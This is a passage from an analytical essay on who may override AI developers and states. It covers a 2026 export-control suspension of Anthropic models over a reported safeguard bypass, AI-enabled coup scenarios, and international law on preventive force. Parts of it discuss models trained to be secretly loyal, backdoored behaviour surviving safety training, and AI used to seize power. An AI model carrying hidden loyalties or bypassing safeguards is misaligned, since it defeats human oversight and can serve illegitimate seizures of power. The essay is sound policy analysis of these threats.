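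The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on June 30. Anthropic's agreement with the government is weak evidence that the original concern was justified, because a developer with two products off the market has a strong reason to accept whatever terms will restore them.

People close to the decision gave two accounts of its ground:

| | A way around the safeguards | Refusal of access |
|---|---|---|
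| Who gave this account | Anthropic, describing the government's concern in June | A White House official, later |
| What was wrong | Users could reportedly bypass the models' protections against misuse | The company had refused to give unfettered access |
| What it would say about Anthropic | Its safeguards had a fault | It would not cooperate |
| Suitable response | Repair the fault, and test rival models for it | Negotiate access, or require it by law |

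The accounts are compatible, since the government might have wanted full access to find out how serious the bypass was. But then it should have said so in June, because Anthropic could have offered a repair, a demonstration or limited access for examiners. If the real reason was the refusal, a repair would not have been enough.

### Judging the letter

The June letter was worse than the March designation at stating the government's grounds. Michael's memo at least committed the government to written reasons that Anthropic and the courts could later examine. After the June letter, the public had only the company's description of the government's concern, followed by a different explanation from an official. The government's best defense is that publishing the details of a bypass would help people use it, but it could have described the type of danger and the conditions for lifting the order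 without describing the method.

Almost no evidence has been published. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models, but it had an interest in saying so. An independent examiner could test this claim by trying the same method on rival models. If the method worked equally well on them, the evidence would support a rule for all developers rather than a special measure against Anthropic. If it worked much better on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government would have had a reason to act against those two models first. Government experts may have run such a test in secret, but people who doubt the government's motives would have no reason to trust a result they can't examine.

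Assessing the White House official's account requires different evidence. An honest company could reasonably refuse unfettered access because it might expose trade secrets or customers' data. An observer would therefore need to know what the government requested, what Anthropic offered instead, and whether other developers had accepted the same request.

Anthropic had very little time to object before it shut the models down. The short notice is easier to defend than the lack of warning in March, because a dangerous weakness in a public model can do harm while the company prepares its objections. But the order lasted 18 days, so the need to act quickly cannot explain why the government did not publish even a summary of its reasons in that time.

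The measure suited neither justification well. American criminals could use a bypass as easily as foreign criminals, and the letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. In practice, the measure also cut off customers who had not misused anything. A narrower measure might have suspended the dangerous functions or required extra monitoring until Anthropic fixed the weakness. If the government's real complaint was that Anthropic had refused it access, the shutdown did not directly improve the government's knowledge of the models, though it put great pressure on the company to give in.

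The government can reply that it had no better tool. Congress had not given any agency a general power to withdraw an unsafe model, and foreign adversaries are a legitimate concern of export law. Just Security partly agrees, writing that without broader safety rules the Commerce Department may be able to issue only one-off private orders. This is a strong argument for a new law, but it only partly justifies the letter, because an agency with an imprecise tool should take more care to explain why it is using it against one company.

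Judicial review was also weaker than in March. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Anthropic used to challenge the Pentagon's decision as arbitrary. If the letter rested on the export law, the company could still have argued that it violated the Constitution or exceeded the authority Congress had granted, but not simply that the government's reasons were poor. Even a fast lawsuit might have come too late, since Lin took 17 days to grant the March injunction, almost as long as the June order lasted.

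Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of the earlier dispute. The timing makes this worth investigating but does not prove it. Different departments issued the two orders, and a real weakness in a model would still pose a risk even if officials disliked the company that made it.

### Michael's October warning

In October 2026, Emil Michael, a senior official, said that the government could use export controls on AI companies that do not cooperate. His remark makes the White House official's account of the June letter more plausible, but it does not establish why the Commerce Department acted in June, since Michael works for a different department.

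There is a reasonable case for such a threat, which could serve as an upper level of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. If a developer refuses to let anyone test a dangerous model, the government has little information about it, and a voluntary testing program cannot compel access. If the threat secures access for competent examiners, the government may never need to carry it out.

"Does not cooperate" is still too vague to support a finding. It could mean that a company hid test results, refused an inspection, kept limits in a military contract or criticized an official. Of these, only hiding test results is clearly dishonest. In the Pentagon case, officials have already treated a refusal to change a contract and public criticism of the government as signs of hostility, so developers have reason to fear a broad interpretation.

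The threat could also discourage developers from reporting weaknesses in their own models, since a report might lead to another unexplained worldwide shutdown.

Michael's warning could become a fair rule only if the government specified in advance what cooperation it requires from every frontier developer. The Super Intelligence Force could propose such a standard, for example that developers must give cleared examiners access to a model within five days of a serious security report, with protection for trade secrets. If a developer refused, the government would have a stated ground for acting and the written request and reply as evidence, and a judge could decide within days whether the company had a good excuse. The government should first order the developer to admit the examiners, and should suspend the model only if the developer defied that order or the reported danger was too serious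 to allow the delay.

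## Whether the controlling authority can be trusted

The last premise of the main argument for override is that the controlling authority has standing, meaning the right to make the decision, and would decide better than the developer. An authority can easily have standing without the competence to decide well, or the reverse, so anyone who defends an override has to show that the authority has both.

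### Standing and competence

METR probably understands AI agents better than most government departments do, but it has no right to order a company to shut one down. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. For example, a doctor may know what her neighbor should eat without having the right to control his diet.

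Joseph Raz connected standing and competence more closely in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by following their own judgment. A developer already has good reason not to endanger the public, so it should obey an agency that judges that danger more accurately than it does, while a less accurate agency's orders would have no authority over it. But several bodies might pass this test at once, and then only the law can determine which of them the developer must obey.

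A democratic government gets its standing from elections and law. Emil Michael relied on this standing when he warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options, according to *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* (Lazarus, 2026). His claim is strong on how the armed forces fight, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. It is weaker for products that a company sells to everyone else, because an official needs a law that gives him the power to control those.

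It is often unclear which part of a government has the power to override an AI developer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the June order against Anthropic exposed this uncertainty. Cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision among themselves.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further, complaining that no specific statute or published criteria limit what the US executive may do to an AI company, that officials need not explain themselves, and that the company cannot appeal. This overstates the gaps in the law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's authority under export control law plausible, though he found the facts unclear, and two courts reviewed the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. The complaint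 about criteria is more convincing. Congress wrote the export laws to keep dangerous goods from foreign adversaries, so they offer little guidance on when a model is too dangerous for the public. An official who uses them for that purpose may have legal authority but no clear limit on his judgment.

Standing can also conflict with competence, because each additional government may strengthen a body's right to act while making it harder for the body to decide anything. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares ways of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. It argues that a project run by a group of countries would be less legitimate than one led by the United Nations, but more feasible and less likely to stall in the Security Council.

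### Pretext, incompetence and secrecy

An official who wants to punish a company for its opinions can usually find a real danger to cite. The Cato Institute fears that this or any future administration could use its powers against a company it considers "too woke" or accuses of spreading misinformation. Sacks fears the same from Democratic regulators. Both would be safer under a law that limited the grounds for an order, because neither can know who will hold office when an agency uses its powers.

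It is hard to prove that an authority is using a danger as a pretext, since the danger may be real even if it is not the authority's reason for acting. The best evidence is how the authority treats other companies with the same fault.

Officials can also get what they want by threatening a company instead of issuing an order. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the government's review of new models as voluntary in name but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, writes that developers comply because they fear provoking something worse, and so never test the government's threats. The Cato Institute calls such pressure jawboning. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress speech. But a company that gives in may not want to sue the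 officials who will review its next model, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often officials abuse their power.

An honest authority may still be incompetent. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, had testified that the order against Anthropic went through no interagency review and did not need one. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the warning behind the order came from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Amazon may well have been right, but an authority that acts on a competitor's tip has particular reason to have other experts check it.

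Officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for approving a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when they delay a safe one. Leicht adds that companies can give only probabilistic answers to security questions, such as that bypasses will probably be rare, and that intelligence officials find these answers unsatisfying. Yet the same government may be too lax about its own uses of AI. Leicht reports that some safety advocates fear security agencies would sacrifice safety to deploy models quickly.

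*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes governments as more patient than companies. It also quotes Dave Kasten, who distinguishes American national security officials who carefully managed nuclear deterrence for decades from those who resemble the officials behind the Iran-Contra affair. In that affair, in the 1980s, officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels after Congress had cut off aid. Whether a government can be trusted, like whether a company can, therefore depends on which part of it makes the decision and what the decision is about.

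Secrecy makes pretext and incompetence harder to correct. Some secrecy is necessary, since nobody should publish instructions for making a weapon. But Leicht warns that secrecy reinforces itself. Once an agency classifies the important information, it can claim that only it knows enough to decide, and outsiders cannot test that claim. After the Hugging Face attack, METR could challenge the early accounts of the agents' motive. If an intelligence agency had conducted that inquiry in secret, those accounts might have gone unchallenged.

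### How AI could help someone seize power

A conventional coup needs soldiers to follow the plotters' orders and civil servants to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing these people's work. They identify three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that help someone take power.

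A head of state would have the easiest access to AI systems that are openly loyal to him. He could replace officials, and later soldiers, with these systems and defend each replacement as a way to save money or keep up with a rival country. None of these steps would need to look like a coup. If he then ordered the systems to arrest his opponents or ignore an election, few people would still be able to stop him.

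The head of an AI company might gain influence over an army through its software. She could have a model trained to be secretly loyal to her, sell it to the armed forces, and rely on it to behave normally until it received a signal. If the model also helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that hidden behavior can survive standard safety training, which is evidence that such a scheme is possible. It does not show that the scheme is likely, and the behavior it tested was much simpler than carrying out a coup.

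Cotra describes how a company whose AI has become far better than everyone else's could, without deceiving the customer, keep the AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the US military. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to check that companies follow both rules.

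Her first proposal conflicts with a common form of override, in which an authority blocks a model's release but lets the company keep using it internally. This makes the public safer from misuse but gives the company the exclusive access Cotra fears. A block on a very capable model should therefore restrict internal use too, as Amodei's proposed law would allow. Forcing the company to sell the model would spread power more widely but also spread any dangerous abilities.

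A takeover has the opposite problem, because a government that already commands the police and the army also gains the company's exclusive access to its AI. Leicht adds that whoever controls the most advanced AI could use it to keep that control, by monitoring competitors and chip use. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which progress accelerates so sharply that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government.

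All these scenarios assume that AI becomes powerful enough to replace large numbers of people or overwhelm armies. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, then both a coup of this kind and the catastrophe that is supposed to justify seizing AI developers are unlikely. Anyone who wants the government to seize developers because their models could overpower the world must therefore also consider what a president could do with those models.

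### Who should hold control

Some people who want to take control from developers would give it to a single national project, while others would keep several companies under regulation or spread a company's ownership widely. The alternative to all of these is control by whichever private company is ahead. That company may be competent, and with a large lead it could slow down because no rival would be close behind. But it has the weakest claim to authority, since its leaders would have no public mandate and outsiders would have few ways to correct them.

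A national project would have a better claim to standing and would end the race among domestic companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether it would also be safer. By pooling chips, a single project could increase America's lead over China, which would give the project more time to pause when its models became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and bureaucracy might slow the American project down. A single project would also have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but thieves would have more reason to attack it. Forethought finds the net effect on both America's lead and security unclear.

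Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because no rival companies would have the skill and motive to expose its misconduct or detect secret loyalties in its models. The project would not need to sell its best models to stay in business, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the president. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but it could later withdraw that permission. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be bad on balance, mainly because of concentrated power, but it is very uncertain about this.

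A well-designed project could reduce some of these dangers. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the United States should create such a project but proposes ways to make one safer. Congress would establish a civilian board of technical experts with binding power over the training of larger models and their use inside the project. One template is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. The technical staff would have to present evidence that a model was safe before training it, using it or giving it wider access to computers or data. The board could approve reversible decisions by a simple majority, but the most consequential ones would need a supermajority. A separate team would estimate the risk, so that the people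 under pressure to finish a model would not also judge how dangerous it was.

Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves the broader problem of concentrated power out of her proposal. The board might therefore approve a model because it reliably does what its users ask, even though a president could ask it to help him stay in office illegally. Even if the project is safe against accidents, it still needs other protections against misuse by the people in charge.

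If several regulated companies built advanced models, rivals could expose one another's misconduct, and the regulator would not control every model. The main disadvantage is that the companies would race one another. Forethought thinks regulation could feasibly reduce the race's worst effects, and that competition may also encourage companies to publish safety research and scrutinize one another's models. The government could require all of them to meet a high security standard. But if a regulator cannot restrain the race, the argument for a single project becomes much stronger.

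The philosopher Nick Bostrom would also change who owns the companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more corporations build AGI and that people around the world be able to buy their shares. Governments would set safety rules, reduce the risk of a state seizing the companies, and require stronger corporate governance. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and says he is not highly confident in it. According to *Open Global Investment*, a comparison and critique on the forum LessWrong, he thinks the model would be robust because it relies on existing property rights, which have been tested more than newly invented institutions.

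Wide ownership would share the profits of AGI among more people, though mainly those with money to invest. It would do less to share control. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means showed that when ownership is scattered among many small shareholders, managers often control the company in practice. A chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in an AI model however many shareholders the company had. For this reason, Bostrom's proposal depends heavily on its safety rules and corporate governance. It is compatible with a government vetoing a dangerous AI model, but not with a government seizing the company and leaving foreign investors with nothing.

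Nobody has built AGI under any of these arrangements, so none of this evidence comes from experience. The arguments still favor vetoes over several companies, possibly combined with wide ownership, rather than a takeover, because a mistaken or malicious veto leaves other centers of power in place.

### Comparing the expected harms

A simple formula shows how the danger of abuse affects the case for an override. An override lowers expected harm only if

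(p − q)H > aA + C

Here *H* is the harm the authority wants to prevent, *p* is the chance of that harm without an override, and *q* is the chance with one. The left side is the expected harm the override prevents. On the right side, *a* is the chance that someone will abuse the power, *A* is the harm from that abuse, and *C* is the certain burden of the override, such as lost services and inspectors' salaries. *H*, *A* and *C* must be in the same unit.

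Suppose an override would reduce the chance of a 1,000-unit harm from 2 percent to 1 percent, preventing 10 units of expected harm. If the override is certain to cause 3 units of harm and has a 5 percent chance of leading to an abuse that causes another 100, its expected harm is 8 units. This is less than the 10 units it prevents, so the override passes. The table shows how the result changes with different numbers.

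| Case | Harm prevented | Expected abuse | Certain cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 5 | 3 | Passes, 10 to 8 |
| Chance of abuse is 10 percent | 10 | 10 | 3 | Fails, 10 to 13 |
| Less competent authority reduces the danger only to 1.5 percent | 5 | 5 | 3 | Fails, 5 to 8 |
| Abuse costs 1,000, as a lasting dictatorship might | 10 | 50 | 3 | Fails, 10 to 53 |
| Inspection: danger falls to 1.5 percent, with a 1 percent chance of an abuse costing 20 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | Passes, 5 to 1.2 |

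In the original example, the override passes if the chance of abuse is below 7 percent. If the abuse would be as bad as the catastrophe itself, the chance must be below 0.7 percent, so a takeover needs much better protection against abuse than an inspection. Inspection prevents only half as much harm as the original override but produces a larger net benefit, 3.8 units compared with 2. An authority should therefore compare an override with milder measures as well as with doing nothing.

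The formula omits the chance that the company would abuse its power. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the company would do so, causing 100 units of harm, and the override would eliminate that chance. This adds 4 units to the benefit, so the second case in the table would pass, 14 to 13. Cotra's worry about powerful companies can therefore justify an override that would otherwise fail, but only if the override removes the company's ability to abuse its power.

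The terms are very hard to estimate. Experts disagree widely about the risk itself, and the formula depends on how much an override would change that risk, which is harder to judge. Supporters and opponents can each choose plausible numbers that give the answer they want. The formula is more useful for showing where they disagree. If both sides accept every number except the chance of abuse, they can discuss whether that chance is above or below 7 percent and what would reduce it.

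The formula's most important omission is rights. An authority might lower expected harm by secretly reading the messages of every AI researcher, or by banning criticism of its decisions. Even if such a measure passed the formula, it would wrong the people it affected. The formula also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them, so it would let an authority ruin one innocent company for a small benefit to everyone else. Rights should first rule out some measures, and the formula can then help choose among the rest.

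### Safeguards and the delay they cause

Published criteria reduce the chance of abuse because an official must act for a reason that was already in law before the dispute began. They don't delay action in an emergency, since the government has already written them. But they can't cover every danger, because nobody can foresee them all. A law could also allow a block on unforeseen grounds but make it expire sooner than a block based on the published criteria.

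Officials would find it harder to invent or exaggerate a danger if an independent body investigated the facts but did not decide how to respond. Better facts should also make the override more effective. Leicht mentions the National Transportation Safety Board as a model, because it can demand evidence about accidents but does not regulate the industry. Its full investigations often take more than a year, which is far too long to wait before blocking a dangerous model. Evaluators embedded in the company could give a preliminary opinion within hours, because they would already know its systems.

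Whether a hearing is worth the wait depends on how quickly the danger grows. In the case with a 10 percent chance of abuse, suppose the harm that an override could prevent grows evenly over 20 days. Each day of delay then reduces the benefit by half a unit. A three-day hearing that lowers the chance of abuse to 5 percent leaves a benefit of 8.5 units against 8 units of expected harm from the override, so the override now passes. If the hearing takes five days, the benefit falls to 7.5 units and the override fails again. If thieves are about to copy the model's weights, even one day may be too long, and the authority should block access first and hold the hearing afterward.

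Judicial review makes abuse less likely, because officials know they will have to defend their reasons, and less harmful, because a judge can end it. It need not delay an urgent order. American law on foreign intelligence lets the attorney general authorize emergency surveillance before a court approves it, as long as the government applies to the court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let an agency block a model at once, but the block would lapse if the agency did not bring its evidence to a judge in time.

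An expiry date mainly limits the harm from an abusive order. If an abusive order would do 100 units of harm over a year at a steady rate, one that ends after 30 days would do only about 8. The date does not delay the original order, though an authority may later need time to prove that a danger still exists. It offers little protection if the same official can renew the order without limit. Under the US law on national emergencies, presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Renewal should therefore require approval from a court or legislature.

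When power is divided, more than one body must agree to an order. Suppose each of two bodies has a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive order. If they decide independently, the chance that both approve it is 1 percent. But if each has a 90 percent chance of approving a justified order, both will approve it only 81 percent of the time, and waiting for the second body delays the order. The protection largely disappears if one president appoints and can dismiss the leaders of both bodies.

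The best way to limit the delay is to require less agreement for a short pause than for a long one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting even a junior member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and if the threat seemed credible, the board would decide within several more hours. She acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage, but a malicious pause would be short because it would need senior approval to continue. A law could likewise let one official block a release for two days and require a second body's consent for a longer block.

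Legislatures can rarely act this quickly, so they have to divide the powers in advance. Leicht wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, even if waiting would produce a better one, because laws written during a crisis often give the executive more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks.

Giving an overridden developer or state a way to regain control, as regulators did for Boeing and the owner of Three Mile Island, shortens a mistaken or abusive override and so limits the harm it does. It does not delay action in an emergency because it applies only after the order. The conditions for regaining control must be specific, since a company can prove that it has repaired a weakness but can hardly prove that it has become "cooperative". A developer with a realistic chance of regaining control also has less reason to hide evidence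 or move its work abroad.

All these safeguards work only if the authority obeys them. Forethought asks what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. An ordinary agency has no special means of resisting a court order to lift a block, but a court might be unable to enforce such an order against a government that controlled all advanced AI and no longer needed the cooperation of its officials or soldiers.

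## Whether an untrustworthy state may be overridden

A company can ask a judge for help if its government wrongly restricts it, but a state that another state has wrongly attacked usually cannot, because the International Court of Justice generally hears a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. This makes it much harder to show that an authority has the standing to override a state than that it may override a company.

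### Sovereign equality and the ban on force

The UN Charter of 1945 rests on the sovereign equality of its members. Luxembourg has as much legal right to run its own affairs as the United States. No state therefore has jurisdiction over another, and neither the United States nor China can legally bind the other by finding that it cannot be trusted with AI.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The Charter makes two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense if an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack. Under Chapter VII, the Security Council may decide that a situation threatens the peace and respond with sanctions or force.

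The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Security Council could treat a reckless AI project as one. But such a decision needs nine of the fifteen members' votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, who include the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. So although the Council has the clearest legal authority to override a state, the two states with the most advanced AI can veto action against themselves.

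### Sovereignty as a trust

Several theories hold that a state can lose its right to be left alone. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people entrust power to a government to protect their lives, liberty and property, and that a government that betrays this trust forfeits its power. He held that the people should judge whether it has done so, because whoever appoints a trustee may decide whether the trustee has done the job. Foreign states did not appoint the government, so this argument gives them no right to remove it.

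Locke gives outsiders a better argument elsewhere. He thought independent governments are in a state of nature toward one another, where anyone may restrain someone who threatens the innocent. A country in danger from its neighbor's AI could appeal to this right. But Locke also thought the great defect of the state of nature is that people judge their own cases and favor themselves. A common government with impartial judges solves this problem within a country, but states have no such government over them. His theory therefore gives each state both a right to restrain dangerous neighbors and a strong reason to doubt its own judgment that a neighbor is dangerous.

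The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent compare states to fiduciaries in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a child's guardian, holds power over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. They argue that international law gives states their powers on similar terms, and that states owe some duties to humanity as well as to their own people. If this is right, foreigners have a claim of their own against a government that endangers them with a careless AI project. But when a guardian fails, a court appoints a replacement, and the neighbors may not appoint themselves. Similarly, a state's breach of duty does not by itself entitle any particular rival to take over its powers.

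The best-known version of conditional sovereignty is the responsibility to protect. In 2001 an international commission proposed that each state is responsible for protecting its own people, and that this responsibility passes to the international community if the state cannot or will not do so. In 2005 the UN's members endorsed a narrower version, which covers only genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and leaves forcible action to the Security Council. A government does not commit any of these crimes merely by training a dangerous AI model.

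### A duty that depends on the regime

In *A Duty to Prevent*, Feinstein and Slaughter (2004) extended the reasoning from massacres to weapons of mass destruction. They proposed that states have a collective duty to keep such weapons from governments that have no internal checks on their power. Opponents in an open society can discover a dangerous program and resist it, but no domestic force in a closed society can stop a ruler who becomes reckless, and foreigners may discover the danger too late. They modeled the duty on gun control, which bans the most dangerous weapons for everyone and puts extra restrictions on people with criminal records.

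Their proposal would also move the burden of proof from the states with suspicions to the state they suspect. The Security Council could then act early, with measures such as sanctions, inspections or a ban on taking part in civilian nuclear programs. Force would be a last resort. If the Council could not agree, the decision could pass to the regional organization nearest to the threat, and then to another broad organization such as NATO. Feinstein and Slaughter would consider action by one state or an informal coalition only after these options had failed.

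Part of this argument applies well to AI. A closed government could hide a training run, and its researchers could not safely resign in public as Jacob Coxon did. But secret projects in democracies sometimes escape internal checks too. Vice President Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb until he became president in April 1945.

Feinstein and Slaughter also limit the duty to cases where it would do some good. They apply it to Kim Jong Il's North Korea but not to Hu Jintao's China, or even Mao's. This limit is prudent, since nobody can safely coerce a large nuclear power. For AI, however, it exempts China, the closed society that matters most, and leaves the duty applying mainly to governments far from the frontier.

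Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the commission on the responsibility to protect, rejected the proposal. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) argued that the rule of law is at risk when it depends on what people are rather than on what they do or are demonstrably likely to do. He wanted credible evidence that a state had both the capacity and the intention to do harm. The less imminent the threat and the weaker the evidence, the more international support he required, and he thought only the Security Council could properly supply it.

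Evans preferred rules that treat Norway and North Korea alike. Norway would probably behave well without them, but he doubted that other states would accept rules that did not apply to everyone. Also in 2004, the Security Council adopted such a rule, Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep WMD away from terrorists. Ashton Carter, a future US defense secretary, similarly complained in *How to Counter WMD* (2004) that the United States had attacked the worst people much more vigorously than the worst weapons.

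The gun control comparison is still partly right, because inspectors would waste time if they gave every state equal attention. But a general rule can take conduct into account without classifying regimes. A treaty could require every state with a very large data center to admit inspectors, who would return more often if the center's records did not match its electricity use. Norway would then get more inspections than North Korea if Norway's records were less accurate.

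After the invasion of Iraq, Slaughter compared intervention to a police search in *The duty to prevent*, writing that a nation should secure the legality of an operation first, as police need a warrant. The comparison works well for most states but not for China or the United States, since either could veto a UN Security Council resolution authorizing intervention against it.

### Preventive force

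Preventive force is hardest to justify because the expected attack may never come. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer allowed a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intended to injure it, was actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He rejected preventive wars against more distant threats. He thought nobody could know enough to calculate that fighting now would be better than fighting later, as defenders of such wars claim, and that states that relied on this calculation would fight "innumerable and fruitless wars".

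In *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004) agreed that a general permission for preventive war would be disastrous. It would allow war in cases where reasonable people disagree about the evidence and frightened leaders judge it badly. It would also turn ordinary decisions, such as where to station troops or which alliance to join, into grounds for attack. But he defended a narrow exception for rogue states, arguing that Britain and France might have avoided a world war by attacking Hitler's Germany before it had rearmed.

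Luban recognizes a rogue state by its militarism, an ideology that favors violence, a history of acting on that ideology, and a growing ability to threaten others. Together these can make an attack so probable that it resembles an imminent one, even if it is years away. He suggests 80 percent as a possible threshold but warns against reaching it by adding up small risks over time. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one attack passes 80 percent after 16 years (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81 percent). But such a state probably has no plan to attack, and the high total mostly reflects the possibility that its plans will change.

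His exception covers only armed attacks that threaten a people's basic rights. If it also covered threats to prosperity, he argues, it would justify Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. He also excludes dangers that don't result from a government's deliberate hostility, because otherwise a country could become a lawful target by emitting large amounts of greenhouse gases. This limit seems to rule out preventive war over the AI danger that worries many people most, losing control of a model, because a government whose laboratory runs that risk is reckless but isn't planning to attack anyone.

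Luban adds that only the likely victim may wage a preventive war, which keeps distant powers from appointing themselves as police. This limit works if the threat is an AI weapon meant for a particular neighbor, but it would restrict almost nobody if the threat were a global loss of control, because every state could call itself a likely victim.

Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, thinks that Luban underestimates the fear a doctrine of preventive war creates. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that two states that both want peace may attack because each expects the other to. Suppose each state would lose 100 units if it suffered a first strike and 30 if it started the war itself. Waiting is better if the chance of being struck is below 30 percent. If both respect a norm against striking first, they may estimate that chance at 5 percent and wait. If both adopt a doctrine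 of preventive war and their estimates rise to 40 percent, both have a reason to attack.

The objection does not apply to an enemy who will attack whatever others do, because a threat gives that enemy no new reason to attack. Shue allows this exception but knew of no government in 2005 that was firmly committed to attacking the United States. He also points out that a preventive threat has to be precise. Vagueness can help deterrence, because an adversary who doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it, but a vague preventive threat frightens governments that had no intention of attacking and so creates new enemies. His example is a remark by John Bolton, then an American arms control official, that Saddam Hussein had kept a "coterie" of nuclear scientists. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ such scientists. A similar standard for AI would cover any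 country with a good computer science department.

Lee argues in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11* that preventive war fails two traditional tests of a just war. It is hardly ever a last resort, because a threat in the indefinite future leaves time for negotiation, alliances or better deterrence. It also tends to be disproportionate, because the danger lies in the intentions of the other state's leaders, and removing that danger requires total victory. The proportionality objection is weaker for AI if destroying one data center would be enough. The last-resort objection could also be weaker if AI progress were too fast for talks to keep up. A defender of force would then have to show that the threat was that close, which would make the case more like ordinary self-defense.

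### Holding accusers to their claims

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) proposes a procedure meant to make preventive force safer. A state that wants to act would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would then present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance that an impartial body will later examine whether its claims were accurate and its actions proportionate. States that turned out to be wrong would face sanctions whether they had proposed the action or opposed it, so a government that blocked action for its own convenience would also risk being penalized. If the Council blocked the proposal, the state could take its case to a coalition of democratic states with similar procedures.

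This scheme addresses Locke's problem that states judge their own cases. A leader who expected an inquiry might leave out the weakest claims. But the impartial body would need the power to punish the United States or China, and neither is likely to grant it. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became skeptical of the democratic coalition, partly because powerful states outside it would see it as a hostile alliance. Lee adds that such restrictions still require controversial judgments that are open to bias, whereas a ban on first use draws a clear line.

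The later examination would also be harder with AI. Inspectors can search for missing weapons after a war, but after an attack on a laboratory they would have to decide whether a model that no longer exists would have escaped. Surviving logs, the laboratory's safety tests and the attacker's intelligence files could help, but the attack might have destroyed much of the best evidence.

### Iraq in 2003

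Iraq under Saddam Hussein was an untrustworthy state by almost any standard. It had invaded Iran and Kuwait, used poison gas on its own citizens, and deceived UN inspectors for years about its weapons. The American and British governments inferred that it was still hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear program.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, set up by the United States to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies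 had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

Saddam's accusers were largely right about his character but wrong about what he possessed. His dishonesty made his denials worthless as evidence, but that did not prove the accusation. Likewise, an AI developer or state that has lied about past accidents may have no dangerous model today.

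Waiting for further inspections can change how confident a government should be that a state has hidden weapons. Suppose the government is 80 percent sure, and a round of inspections would find the weapons 70 percent of the time if they existed. If the first round finds nothing, the government's confidence should fall to about 55 percent. If a second, independent round also finds nothing, it should fall to about 26 percent. A government that treats each failure as a sign of clever concealment stays at 80 percent. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the suspected state encourages this mistake, because no inspection can completely prove that something does not exist.

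Feinstein and Slaughter argue that their principle would have produced a better policy than the invasion of Iraq. The Security Council could have kept inspectors in Iraq because of Saddam's record and ambitions, and sought to prosecute him for his crimes in the 1980s. That policy would have been much less harmful if the intelligence was wrong. Luban notes that even if Iraq had been building new weapons, the likely targets were Iran or perhaps Israel, so on his account those countries might have had grounds for preventive war, but the United States and Britain would not. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme would have required sanctions against the governments that made the false claims, but no international body punished either government.

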